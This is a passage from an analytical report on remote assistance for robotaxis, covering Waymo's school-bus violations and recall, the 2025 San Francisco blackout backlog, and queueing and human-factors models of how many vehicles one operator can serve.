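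Five human drivers passed the same bus. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, claims in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the company performs better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly calculates that Waymo's violation rate may be ten times theirs. Neither Peña nor Koopman gives the figures needed to check the comparison. It matters less for remote assistance than the fact that the car had already avoided the human drivers' mistake and then made it after consulting a person.

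### The recall and the later incidents

Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, for a different reason. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles with software that sometimes made them move off again after stopping or slowing for a school bus. The ADS has features to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, it sometimes calculated that the car might be blocking the bus it was waiting for, and drove on to clear the road.

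Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November, eight weeks before the January incident. The corrected ADS no longer puts clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. This rule works only if the software has established that the lights are flashing or the arm is out. In January, the car asked the agent whether they were, and the agent answered "No", so the correction may have worked as intended without helping. Investigators have not established whether the earlier fault played any part.

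*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo had met the Austin school district in December 2025 to review the collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions". The meeting is consistent with the system having difficulty reading the lights, but it does not show that they were difficult to read on 12 January.

The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause. When it opened the investigation in January 2026, CBS News reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027. Koopman expected 12 to 24 months. The agency has since added an incident from 25 March 2026, when a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus that had stopped for children, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The article does not mention remote assistance, so the incident cannot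 be counted as a second wrong answer from a remote assistant.

On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The inquiry will look for the causes of the later incidents and could show how many involved an agent's answer. The January incident is so far the only one with a published exchange between the car and a person.

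### Whether the vehicle can reject a wrong answer

Some companies give stronger assurances than others that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. James Owens, Nuro's chief legal and policy officer, writes that the company's system is designed to override inputs that could create a safety risk. McNamara adds that Waymo checks in every software release that its cars reject unsafe path suggestions as designed. Steakley, writing for Tesla, describes a "safety envelope" with limits on speed and acceleration and checks on the connection and the vehicle's condition, but she does not say that the ADS rejects bad suggestions.

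When an obstacle is visible, the car's sensors provide evidence of it whether or not the agent noticed it.

A car could pass every collision check and still break the law, because an unlawful manoeuvre may not involve any obstacle. In its recall report, Waymo states that the sensors designed to detect people and avoid collisions remained fully functional while its cars drove past stopped school buses. Cars must stop for the bus because a child may run out from behind it, where neither the car nor the agent can see her, and the car may then have too little time to stop. Waymo accepts in the same report that driving past may carry a higher risk of collision than waiting.

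The ADS has even less protection against a wrong answer to a question that it could not settle itself. A calculation with assumed figures shows why. Suppose that the ADS treats an operator's answer as evidence and combines it with its own estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Suppose also that operators give the correct answer 98 per cent of the time, whether or not the signals are active. If *p* is the probability that the ADS gave to active signals before it sent the question, the probability after a "No" is:

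0.02*p* / (0.02*p* + 0.98(1 − *p*))

| Probability of active signals before the answer | Probability after a "No" |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 95 per cent |

An ADS that was almost certain the school bus was active would have good reason to disregard the assistant's answer and stay where it was. One that began 95 per cent sure should also wait, since the answer would still leave a 28 per cent chance that the bus was active, which is far too high to risk passing it. But an ADS that began at 50 per cent would be left with only a 2 per cent chance, and it might well drive on. Vehicles are most likely to need a person when they are this unsure, which is also when they have the least evidence to set against the person's mistake.

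No company has disclosed how much weight its software gives an operator's answer. If the software replaced its own estimate with the operator's, even a vehicle that had been almost certain would lose its protection against a wrong answer. But a Waymo car that requests confirmation only as an extra safeguard should have strong evidence of its own. The strength of the companies' assurance therefore depends partly on why the vehicle sent the request.

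Senator Markey's office argues that the school bus case casts doubt on the assurance, and it does if "unsafe advice" includes advice that leads a vehicle to break a safety law. Nobody stepped into the car's path, so the case does not show that the car would have hit a child who did. The companies could reasonably claim that their vehicles check for imminent collisions, but in several of the letters they claim more than that.

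### Advice that weakens the vehicle's own check

An operator's answer may also weaken the collision check, which is why Shi and colleagues require her to keep watching when her advice has led the vehicle outside its operational design domain. She can follow this rule only if she knows that her answer has taken the vehicle outside that domain. If she mistakes a low kerb for a shadow, she will believe that the vehicle is on ordinary road and that she may stop watching. A company could reduce this risk by having the software flag every answer that cancels a detected object, so that the operator would not have to decide whether to keep watching.

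Watching also achieves little unless the operator can act on what she sees. Shi and colleagues cite Wolf and co-workers' category of "remote intervention", which includes starting a safe stop without taking over the driving. The stop command would still reach the vehicle only after the operator had noticed the problem and reacted, so it suits slow manoeuvres better than fast ones.

Waymo returns agents to the pool once the car proceeds, which leaves them little opportunity for this monitoring. McNamara does not mention an exception for answers that lead the car to disregard an object, though Waymo may have one in its unpublished internal procedures.

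### Accepting too readily and intervening too readily

Approving a vehicle's plans can encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests without enough independent checking. The vehicle has already drawn up the plan, it has sensors the operator lacks, and most of its earlier proposals turned out well. Agreeing may also take one click, while refusing may mean drawing another path.

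The opposite error is to intervene when the vehicle would have managed alone. An operator who approves plans makes this error when she rejects a safe plan or reroutes a car around a queue that was about to clear.

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, studied needless intervention in a simulator at Coventry University. Twenty-four participants watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles, each for 15 minutes, on a single 50-inch screen. Each vehicle was shown in its own video and stopped from time to time, for about 20 seconds on average. Participants had to identify stuck vehicles and hand them to another, imaginary operator.

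The display showed them how long a vehicle had been stationary and gave a reason in a text message, such as "Stopped In Congestion". If the vehicle needed help, the message included a request for it. A coloured border showed the vehicle's own assessment of the risk. After a vehicle had stood still for ten seconds, its border could turn amber, meaning that it would probably move again soon.

To test the amber alert, Bogg and Birrell removed it from the last event of one vehicle in each trial, although the vehicle stood still for much longer than ten seconds. Half of these events were designed to prompt an intervention and half needed none. Participants intervened more often without the alert, whereas Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more of the vehicles that needed help. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's results under two conditions, found this increase both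 in events designed to prompt an intervention (Z = −2.858, p = .004) and in those that needed none (Z = −3.166, p = .002). The alert therefore reduced needless interventions, but also some useful ones.

Bogg and Birrell attribute the result to a preference for acting over waiting and to the mental tension of an unfinished task, but they measured neither. A simpler explanation may be the border colour. Participants had learned that a green border meant the vehicle was moving, so if the border stayed green on a stationary car, they had reason to suspect a fault and call for help. The events without an alert also came last in each trial, so tiredness or impatience may have contributed.

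The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene, with a correlation of .828. Stops to pick up or drop off passengers accounted for 53.7 per cent of needless interventions. These stops lasted 45.2 seconds on average, and participants could not see what was happening inside the vehicle. One participant explained that, as time passed without new information, it became harder to believe that the stop was deliberate. Stops at traffic lights lasted 21 seconds and accounted for 22.4 per cent of needless interventions.

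Participants usually followed the vehicle's messages, intervening in 92 per cent of the events in which it requested intervention and leaving it alone in 94 per cent of the others. These figures could indicate automation bias, but participants who checked each message carefully would produce the same figures if the messages were usually right. To tell which happened, researchers would have to include misleading messages and count how many people followed them. The participants were also watching a fleet continuously and passing problems on. An operator who joins only to approve a plan has a different task and could make errors at quite different rates.

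The Austin agent's mistake does not fit either description well. The car had stopped, and its prompt did not propose a manoeuvre, so the agent was not accepting a bad plan. Nor was the agent interrupting a car that would otherwise have continued safely. Pressure to get a stationary car moving could have influenced the agent, as it may have influenced people in the simulator, but the NTSB has not reported how long the car waited or how the agent reached the answer.

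Companies can influence whether their agents tend to approve too readily or refuse unnecessarily. Waymo and Motional both measure how quickly agents handle requests, which may encourage quick approval. Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent has had further training, which may encourage caution. How these pressures balance depends on whether reviewers count an unnecessary refusal as a mistake, which neither company has explained.

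### How the errors add up

Another example with assumed figures shows how hard it is to judge an operator by her results. Suppose vehicles send 1,000 plans for approval, 20 of them unsafe. The operator refuses 80 per cent of the unsafe plans and 5 per cent of the safe ones.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Safe plans | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

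The operator reduces the number of unsafe plans that go ahead from 20 to 4, but she also holds up 49 safe ones. Only about a quarter of her refusals (16 of 65) are right, so a manager who looked only at the refusals might conclude that she is too cautious.

Her overall score would also be misleading. She decides correctly in 94.7 per cent of the 1,000 cases, while a colleague who approved every proposal without looking would be correct in 98 per cent. Ranking operators by this score would put the colleague above her, so a company has to count missed dangers separately from needless refusals and give the missed dangers more weight.

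The company also has to find its operators' mistakes. Steakley writes that Tesla's senior staff audit help requests at random. With the figures above, a random sample of 50 proposals would contain one unsafe plan on average, and fewer than one sample in five would include a plan that the operator wrongly approved. Reviewers would learn more by selecting difficult cases, including those in which the vehicle or another road user had to brake soon after an approval. Refused plans are harder to assess because the vehicle never carried them out. A simulation can estimate what would have happened, and May Mobility already builds simulations of sessions that its agents could have handled better.

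Better software would not necessarily make the operator's task easier. If only 5 of the 1,000 proposals were unsafe and she were as accurate as before, she would catch four and miss one, but she would still refuse about 50 safe plans. Only about 7 per cent of her refusals would be right. If reviewers keep telling her that her refusals were unnecessary, she may start to approve more readily. If her catch rate then fell from 80 to 40 per cent, she would approve three unsafe plans instead of one.

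The vehicle's own checks may stop some of the plans that a remote assistant wrongly approves. But if a plan was unlawful or mistaken from the start, it had already passed those checks when the vehicle proposed it, and repeating them with the same sensors and rules will probably give the same result.

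## How many vehicles one operator can serve

An operator who checks each plan carefully takes longer, and other vehicles may be waiting for her. How many vehicles she can serve depends on how often they request help, how long each request takes her and how long a vehicle can reasonably wait. Researchers who studied people controlling several robots started with a simpler estimate that leaves out waiting time.

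### Fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate, from two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working again. For a robotaxi, neglect time is the driving time between two requests, and interaction time is the handling time.

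Suppose a taxi drives for nine minutes and then occupies the operator for one. It needs a tenth of her time, so in principle she could serve ten such taxis in turn. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + handling time) / handling time = neglect time / handling time + 1

The added 1 is the vehicle she is helping while the others drive. Fan-out is an upper limit, which she could reach only if she worked without a pause and each vehicle asked for help at the exact moment she finished with the previous one. Researchers can also measure fan-out directly by giving a person more and more robots until another one no longer improves the result. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use the equation in reverse to calculate how much effort each interaction takes from the measured fan-out.

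Olsen and Goodrich divide that effort into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan as commands. They think understanding the situation, or "context acquisition", is probably the largest contributor to the upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. In a pooled service, software chooses the vehicle for the operator. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that automatic selection may make the situation take longer to understand, because the operator, like a remote assistant dropping in on a vehicle, doesn't know why this robot needs help.

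The two durations in the formula also affect each other. As a fleet grows, an operator knows less about each vehicle and may need longer to understand each scene, so a fan-out calculated from a small fleet may be too high for a large one. A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without increasing the work it does. A robotaxi that failed to detect that it needed help, the case Koopman warned about, would also have a longer neglect time and so raise the company's fan-out.

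### Waiting for someone who is busy or unaware

Two vehicles may need help at the same time, or the operator may not realise that one of them needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both kinds of delay to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait in the queue + wait from lost situation awareness) + 1

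They measured these waits in a simulated mission against air defences. Each of the 12 participants, most of whom had military and flying experience, supervised four drones. The drones flew planned routes, and participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, seven times in one 30-minute session and 13 times in another. Three people used each of four versions of the display. The simplest was a table of text. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds.

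Interactions lasted 81.5 seconds on average, and waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. Waits caused by lost situation awareness averaged 263.7 seconds but varied enormously. In the harder session, including both kinds of wait lowered the estimated number of drones one person could handle by 36 per cent with the most automated display and by up to 67 per cent with the others. A display that recommended ways to avoid busy periods did badly. Participants using it became absorbed in improving the schedule and overlooked drones that needed them.

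The percentages are rough because only three people used each display, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising from so few. They also inferred that a participant had lost awareness when a drone needed attention and the participant was doing nothing else. Someone who had noticed the problem and was thinking about it before her first click would have looked the same, so the 263.7 seconds may include some thinking time.

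Remote assistance should shorten this kind of wait, because the vehicle signals that it needs help and the operator does not have to notice the problem. The wait remains when the vehicle fails to detect the problem itself. In a pooled service, the operator who answers also needs time to understand an unfamiliar situation. Cummings and Mitchell call this "cognitive reorientation" and could not measure it, because their software recorded when a participant selected a drone but not when she understood what was wrong with it.

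The wait in the queue fits the formula poorly. While one vehicle waits, the operator is working on another, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. The wait also depends on the number of vehicles, which is what the formula is supposed to calculate. A wait measured with four drones is therefore a poor guide to the wait with 100 taxis. Cummings and Mitchell intended their formula as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction. Queueing theory is a better tool for modeling the waits.

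### A queue for 100 vehicles

In a hypothetical fleet of 100 vehicles, each vehicle drives for two hours on average before it needs help, and an operator takes 60 seconds to handle each request. Fan-out is then 7,200 / 60 + 1 = 121 vehicles, so one operator seems to be enough, with room for 21 more.

The fleet sends about 50 requests an hour, which is 50 minutes of work, so she is busy 83 per cent of the time. But the requests arrive at random. Sometimes none comes for several minutes, and sometimes four come in one minute. She can't use the quiet minutes to answer requests that haven't arrived yet, so a queue builds up whenever they bunch. For one operator, the standard formula is:

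mean wait = handling time × share of time busy / share of time free

With these figures, a vehicle would wait an average of five minutes (60 seconds × 0.833 ÷ 0.167 = 300 seconds) before the operator looked at its pictures. The wait rises steeply as the operator's free time shrinks, and with 121 vehicles she would have none.

When several operators share one queue, the mean wait is the probability that all of them are busy multiplied by the average wait of the vehicles that find them busy. The Erlang C formula gives that probability. With two operators, both are busy about 25 per cent of the time, and a vehicle that has to wait does so for 51 seconds on average, so the mean wait across all requests is about 13 seconds. Although one operator was enough by the fan-out estimate, adding the second cuts the mean wait by more than 95 per cent.

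| Requests per hour | Operators | Handling time | Share of time busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 60 seconds | 83 per cent | 300 seconds |
| 50 | 2 | 60 seconds | 42 per cent | 13 seconds |
| 50 | 2 | 90 seconds | 63 per cent | 58 seconds |
| 150 | 2 | 60 seconds | No free time | Grows without limit |
| 150 | 4 | 60 seconds | 63 per cent | 13 seconds |

In the third row, the operator needs an extra 30 seconds per request to understand the scene. This delays the vehicle being helped by 30 seconds, and the vehicles behind it also wait 45 seconds longer on average. The time from request to answer roughly doubles, from about 73 seconds to about 148. A display that saved the operator those 30 seconds would bring it back down to about 73.

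If requests triple, the fleet produces 150 minutes of work an hour, but two operators can do only 120, so the backlog grows by 30 requests an hour. After three hours, 90 vehicles are waiting, and a new request would wait about 45 minutes. A third operator would stop the backlog from growing but leave a mean wait of 84 seconds. A fourth would be needed to bring the mean wait back to 13 seconds.

These results assume that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that handling times vary widely, with many short requests and a few long ones. They also assume that operators take requests in order, any operator can answer any request, and no vehicle gives up waiting. If every request took exactly 60 seconds, the single operator's mean wait would halve to 150 seconds. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that a waiting vehicle can't send a second request. With that correction,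 for exactly 100 vehicles, the single operator's mean wait is still about 205 seconds.

The mean wait can also obscure the long waits, which matter most. With two operators and 60-second requests, three-quarters of vehicles get an operator immediately, but about 8 per cent wait for more than a minute. That is too long for a taxi stopped across a tram line, even if it would be acceptable at the kerb.

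Much of the second operator's benefit comes from pooling. If each operator served only her own 50 vehicles, the mean wait would be 43 seconds instead of 13, because one would sometimes sit idle while vehicles queued for the other. Waymo's certificates for different kinds of request limit this advantage, because a free agent who lacks the right certificate can't take a waiting request.

Short waits also don't guarantee that operators have a manageable workload. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which people's performance deteriorated significantly once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The single operator in the example is well past that point, so her answers might be worse as well as delayed.

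### Requests that arrive together

Requests for help from vehicles in the same city are correlated. A storm, a parade or a police cordon can leave dozens of vehicles needing help at once, and because they run the same software, they tend to have trouble with the same situations. A stopped vehicle can also cause further requests by blocking those behind it.

Suppose 40 of the 100 vehicles in the example meet the same problem and ask for help in the same minute. Two operators can together handle two requests a minute, but ordinary requests keep arriving, so clearing the queue takes them about 34 minutes. The 40 requests add only about 3 per cent to the day's total of 1,200, so a manager looking at daily averages would hardly notice the backlog.

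When one event prompts many requests at once, each request may also take longer to handle, because the event often makes the scene harder to understand. But an operator who has worked out how a junction is operating could answer requests from every car that reaches it. The company would benefit from this only if its software grouped requests by place and cause instead of assigning each one to whichever operator is free.

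Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested how one person handles several requests at once. Twenty-three people from outside the industry guided between one and four simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks. All the requests in a trial arrived together, and participants had 120 seconds to resolve them. In pilot tests, handling four requests had been highly demanding. Participants in the main study could handle several requests in parallel, but they performed worse.

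The way participants answered also affected how many requests they resolved. At the default zoom, choosing among paths the system offered took at least three inputs per vehicle, placing waypoints took seven and dragging out a line took ten. Participants resolved the fewest requests by dragging. A company can therefore change the handling time, and the number of operators it needs, by changing how operators answer. Colley and colleagues left out network delay and used only one kind of scene, so their study doesn't show how many vehicles one person can safely serve.

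### The San Francisco blackout

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 began with a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E. At one point, 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went out along the city's main roads, and police directed vehicles by hand at some junctions.

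The requests came from the confirmation checks that the cars sometimes make at dark signals. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March that the cars at first crossed dark junctions with few problems, The Voice of San Francisco reported. As the outage continued into the evening, he said, the cars came to more dark junctions and sent more requests, which increasingly overloaded the assistants.

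KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from the same hearing that the cars idled while they waited. The queueing example likewise assumes that no vehicle leaves the queue before an operator responds. That assumption doesn't ordinarily hold at Waymo, because its cars resolve most of their questions before an agent replies, which keeps the queue short. During the blackout, many cars evidently did not, so they stayed in the queue.

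A rough calculation suggests that the number of dark junctions alone does not explain the backlog. If every one of the 7,000 crossings Waymo counted had produced a request that took a minute to handle, 70 agents, the number Waymo gave in February, could have answered them all in 100 minutes. The disruption lasted overnight. Either the requests came in short bursts, as Waymo's phrase "concentrated spike" implies, or the agents needed much longer than a minute, or far fewer than 70 were free. Some cars may also have sent repeated requests. Waymo's account omits the number of requests and the handling times, which are needed to tell which explanation is right.

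*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. KQED gave the figure as more than 1,500 robotaxis. If the data counted stoppages, fewer cars may have been involved, because one car could stall at several junctions.

Robotaxis stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, blocking fire engines, buses and, in some cases, other robotaxis. According to the commentary for Stanford CIS, clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats every vehicle as independent. An agent could then spend time helping a car at the back of the jam that still can't move.

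At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of the hearing. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had told the state regulator in January of a "small number of instances" of obstruction. Three is a small number, but the length of a blockage matters more than the count when an ambulance is waiting.

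The overload also affected the phone line for emergency crews. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA reports that Waymo blamed its slow answers on the same surge of remote assistance requests. The crews therefore had trouble reaching the company when its cars were most in their way. A staffing estimate that counts only requests from vehicles will miss calls to this line.

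Waymo eventually paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Its spokesman told KQED that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve cars 62 times, and that first responders moved a car twice.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that a car that meets a dark signal during a known outage can cross more decisively. It also revised its confirmation checks to suit the larger fleet. Reducing requests is more effective than hiring, at least for this kind of event. In the example of 100 vehicles, a company whose requests triple must go from two operators to four to keep the same mean wait, and it needs the extra two only for the few hours the event lasts.

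An update helps only if engineers anticipated the event. One written for power cuts will not help cars that meet flooded streets or the aftermath of an earthquake, which could also produce many requests at once. For such cases, Waymo needs spare staff or a way to decide which requests go first. It told the city that it had introduced a kind of triage for operational problems, trained its hotline staff further and improved its ability to add people during major incidents. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, could not tell the hearing how many people it had added.

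San Francisco's supervisors, who are the city's legislators, also questioned Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines. Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage. He is probably right about latency, which hardly matters in a queue that lasts minutes or hours. Neither side offered evidence on whether assistants who knew the city would have handled its junctions faster.

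Jain also told the supervisors that Waymo analyses demand and can increase the supply of assistance in response. McNamara writes that the company plans staffing from records of requests by city and time of day, and from projected trips and mileage. With these records, Waymo should be able to predict demand well for an ordinary Saturday evening, but not when a substation will catch fire. The December backlog shows that adding staff during the event did not keep up with demand.

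Nalevanko writes that Zoox also watches how busy its operators are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This prevents some future requests, but operators must still answer requests from cars already on the road. It works best if the company acts before a queue forms, but at that point a manager may be reluctant to turn customers away.

San Francisco had another large disruption in 2026. KQED later reported that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood had submitted a letter of inquiry about a Waymo traffic breakdown on 4 July. The breakdown would count as a second failure of remote assistance only if the cars were waiting for answers. If street closures or crowds left them with nowhere to go, more assistants would not have helped.

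### What a vehicle-to-operator ratio leaves out

Waymo's February figures of about 70 agents on duty and 3,000 vehicles give a ratio of about 43 vehicles per agent. This ratio measures staffing across the fleet. Waymo runs a pooled service in which no agent watches 43 vehicles, so the ratio can't be compared with the number of vehicles on one person's screens in assigned supervision.

Even as a measure of staffing, the ratio of vehicles to operators depends on whether one counts all the operators employed or only those on duty. KQED reported that Waymo "employs" 70 remote operators, but the letter to Senator Markey gives 70 as the number on duty at any time. If agents work 40 hours a week, a company needs about 294 of them to keep 70 on duty day and night, before allowing for holidays or sickness. That would be about ten vehicles per employee. The number of vehicles in use is also uncertain,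 since some of the 3,000 will be charging or in a depot at any moment.

The same ratio is also compatible with cars that need help at very different rates. McNamara writes that the fleet drives more than four million miles a week, which is at least 340 miles for every hour an agent is on duty. If agents spent 60 per cent of their time on requests that took 20 seconds each, they would answer one request for about every three miles driven. If they spent 20 per cent on requests that took a minute each, they would answer one for about every 28 miles. The ratio would be 43 in both cases, although the cars would need help nine times as often in the first.

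A large company can give quicker answers than a small one with the same ratio of vehicles to operators. In the queueing example, one operator served 100 vehicles, which waited 300 seconds on average. Ten operators serving 1,000 such vehicles would be just as busy, but the mean wait would fall to about 18 seconds, because all ten are much less likely to be occupied at once. This advantage depends on the requests being independent, so it disappears in a blackout. A legal cap on the number of vehicles per operator would have to allow for fleet size, or it would restrict small and large fleets very unequally.

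None of the other six companies that answered Markey gave a ratio. Waymo listed its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential business information, although the same letter contains the two numbers needed to calculate one. It again declined to give the ratio at the San Francisco hearing. The supervisors could not have judged from the ratio alone whether Waymo could cope with another bad evening. They would also have needed the number of requests at the busiest time, the handling times, and the longest wait that Waymo considers acceptable for a car blocking a street.

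## Attention when several vehicles need the same person

Even if a company has enough staff to keep the queue short, an operator may overlook the vehicle that most needs her. Suppose she is helping the taxi at the burst water main when another taxi stops across a tram line elsewhere in the city. In assigned supervision, she may be responsible for both taxis. She then has to notice the new request, decide whether it is more urgent and, if she switches, remember later what she had already checked at the burst main. In a pooled service, software sends the new request to a free colleague or holds it until someone is free.

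Pooling therefore removes some demands on her attention, but she can still get tired, rush or confuse one street with another.

### Quiet periods and sudden peaks

People get worse at watching for rare events the longer they watch. Psychologists call the ability to keep watching vigilance, or sustained attention. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour. This may be because constant watching is tiring, or because attention drifts when almost every glance confirms that nothing has changed.

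Declining vigilance mostly affects assigned supervision, in which the operator may have to spot a stuck vehicle that has not asked for help. In a pooled service, an alert announces each request, but dangerous requests can still be rare. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 proposed plans were unsafe, so an operator who handled 25 requests an hour would see an unsafe plan about once every two hours. Although she would be busy, she would come to expect safe plans because nearly all the plans she saw were safe.

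A remote assistant's workload can jump within seconds from almost nothing to more than she can manage. When several vehicles need help at once, she has less time for each and must keep the others in mind while she works on one. To save time, she may check fewer camera views or accept whatever the vehicle proposes.

In assigned supervision, one person has to handle all the requests from a group of vehicles, even when several arrive at once. If each vehicle needs a minute of help every two hours, the chance that another of the same person's vehicles asks for help during that minute is about 3 per cent with five vehicles, 7 per cent with ten and 21 per cent with 30. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review from Coventry University, notes that some commercial models have one person supervising more than 30. The percentages assume that vehicles need help independently, so they would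 be much higher during a storm or a power cut that affected many vehicles at once.

A pooled service spreads a peak in requests across all the operators on duty and can still assign each operator only one vehicle at a time. Some pressure remains, because an operator who can see the queue growing may hurry.

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how demanding people found it to monitor automated ground vehicles and aircraft in hazardous situations. Workload rose with the demands of the situation in every condition they tested. This is to be expected, but some correlation was likely anyway because the same people rated both, using questionnaires with overlapping content.

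Questionnaires also interrupt the work or come after it. In a user study for the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Walocha, Valerio and colleagues looked for bodily signs of workload instead (*Understanding Effects and Physiological Correlates of Operator Workload Across Remote Assistance Scenarios*, 2025). A reliable sign would let a control room detect an overloaded operator before she made a mistake. A DLR dissertation, *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface*, suggests that a workplace could eventually adapt to the operator's state.

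### Leaving one scene for another

Operators lose time whenever they switch vehicles. At the burst main, the operator has worked out where the worker is standing, which lane the oncoming cars are using and which way each camera faces. None of this helps her at the tram line, so she has to start again. When she returns to the burst main, some of what she remembers is out of date.

Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to understand a scene and 10 seconds to check it again after an interruption. She spends 40 seconds looking if she handles two taxis one after the other, but 50 if she leaves the first halfway through and comes back to it. The extra 10 seconds arise in assigned supervision, or wherever an operator can have several sessions open. She avoids them if a pooled service lets her finish with one vehicle before it assigns her the next.

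Operators can also confuse one scene with another. An operator may remember seeing a clear lane beyond the obstacle when she actually saw it at the previous junction, or she may read one vehicle's request while looking at another's video. Mixing up videos is more likely under assigned supervision, because her screens show several at once. Remembering the wrong junction is also a risk in a pool, where successive vehicles may be the same model, with the same camera angles, and appear in the same window.

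It is unclear how often operators confuse one vehicle's situation with another's. Colley and colleagues, whose participants handled up to four vehicles at a time, logged missed requests and poor paths but not these confusions. Researchers could test for them by showing an operator two similar junctions that differ in one important detail and counting the answers that would have been right for the other junction.

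### Which vehicle has to wait

An operator working on a difficult scene may not notice an alert from another waiting vehicle, because she has already put effort into the first problem and feels close to solving it. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, some participants overlooked drones in this way while improving the schedule. A robotaxi should be harder to overlook because, unlike those drones, it usually stops and sends a request for help, but it may block a street until someone responds.

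In a pooled service, a colleague can take the waiting vehicle. An operator who spends too long on one scene still reduces the pool's capacity, which matters most when the other operators are busy.

An operator with two requests can also answer the wrong one first, because the newest alert may be the most noticeable and the easiest request the most tempting. Suppose a taxi at the kerb needs 20 seconds of help and the taxi on the tram line needs 60. Helping the taxi at the kerb first gives the shorter average wait for help, 10 seconds instead of 30. But if the blocked tram has 40 people on board, this also delays them by a combined 800 seconds. Helping the taxi on the tram line first delays the passenger at the kerb by 60 seconds.

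Pooling moves the choice of which vehicle to help first from the operator to the software. Someone still has to write the rule for that choice, and a poor rule will repeatedly put the wrong vehicle first. Serving requests in order of arrival, for example, ignores what each vehicle is blocking.

### Ten lorries between two hubs

Most of these difficulties came up in *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023), a simulator study by the Swedish research institute RISE and the lorry maker Scania. Fifteen Scania employees each supervised ten automated lorries travelling between two goods terminals. The task was assigned supervision, with some remote driving. Participants had to keep the lorries evenly spaced, delaying them at the terminals if necessary, and respond to messages and alerts.

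One workstation had a mouse, keyboard and speakers, and another had a steering wheel and pedals. The screens showed a list of the lorries with their speeds and delays, a map, a diagram of the time gaps between lorries, and the camera views of a selected lorry. An alert sounded and appeared in three places. A banner with a red border disappeared after a few seconds to avoid distracting a busy operator, but the list entries stayed until the participant acknowledged or cleared them.

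A researcher introduced events during a session of about an hour and a half:

| Event | What the participant had to do |
|---|---|
| Roadworks delayed lorries | Nothing |
| Sensors could not confirm that a puddle was safe to cross | Drive the lorry through it |
| A bathtub blocked part of the road | Permit the lorry to cross the side line |
| A lorry needed to reach a loading bay | Drive it there |
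| Sensors stopped working properly | Start a safe stop |

Several participants thought that one person could monitor ten lorries without difficulty, as long as nothing else was happening. They worried about several lorries having problems at once, or one problem causing others. Their estimate of ten therefore doesn't show how many lorries one person could monitor when such problems occur.

Even with ten, several participants missed alerts. Some asked for a ranking so they would know when to drop one task for another. Andersson and colleagues point out that such a ranking can't depend only on the lorry's condition. A lorry that stops at a terminal entrance soon holds up several others, but one with the same fault in a parking bay may not hold up any.

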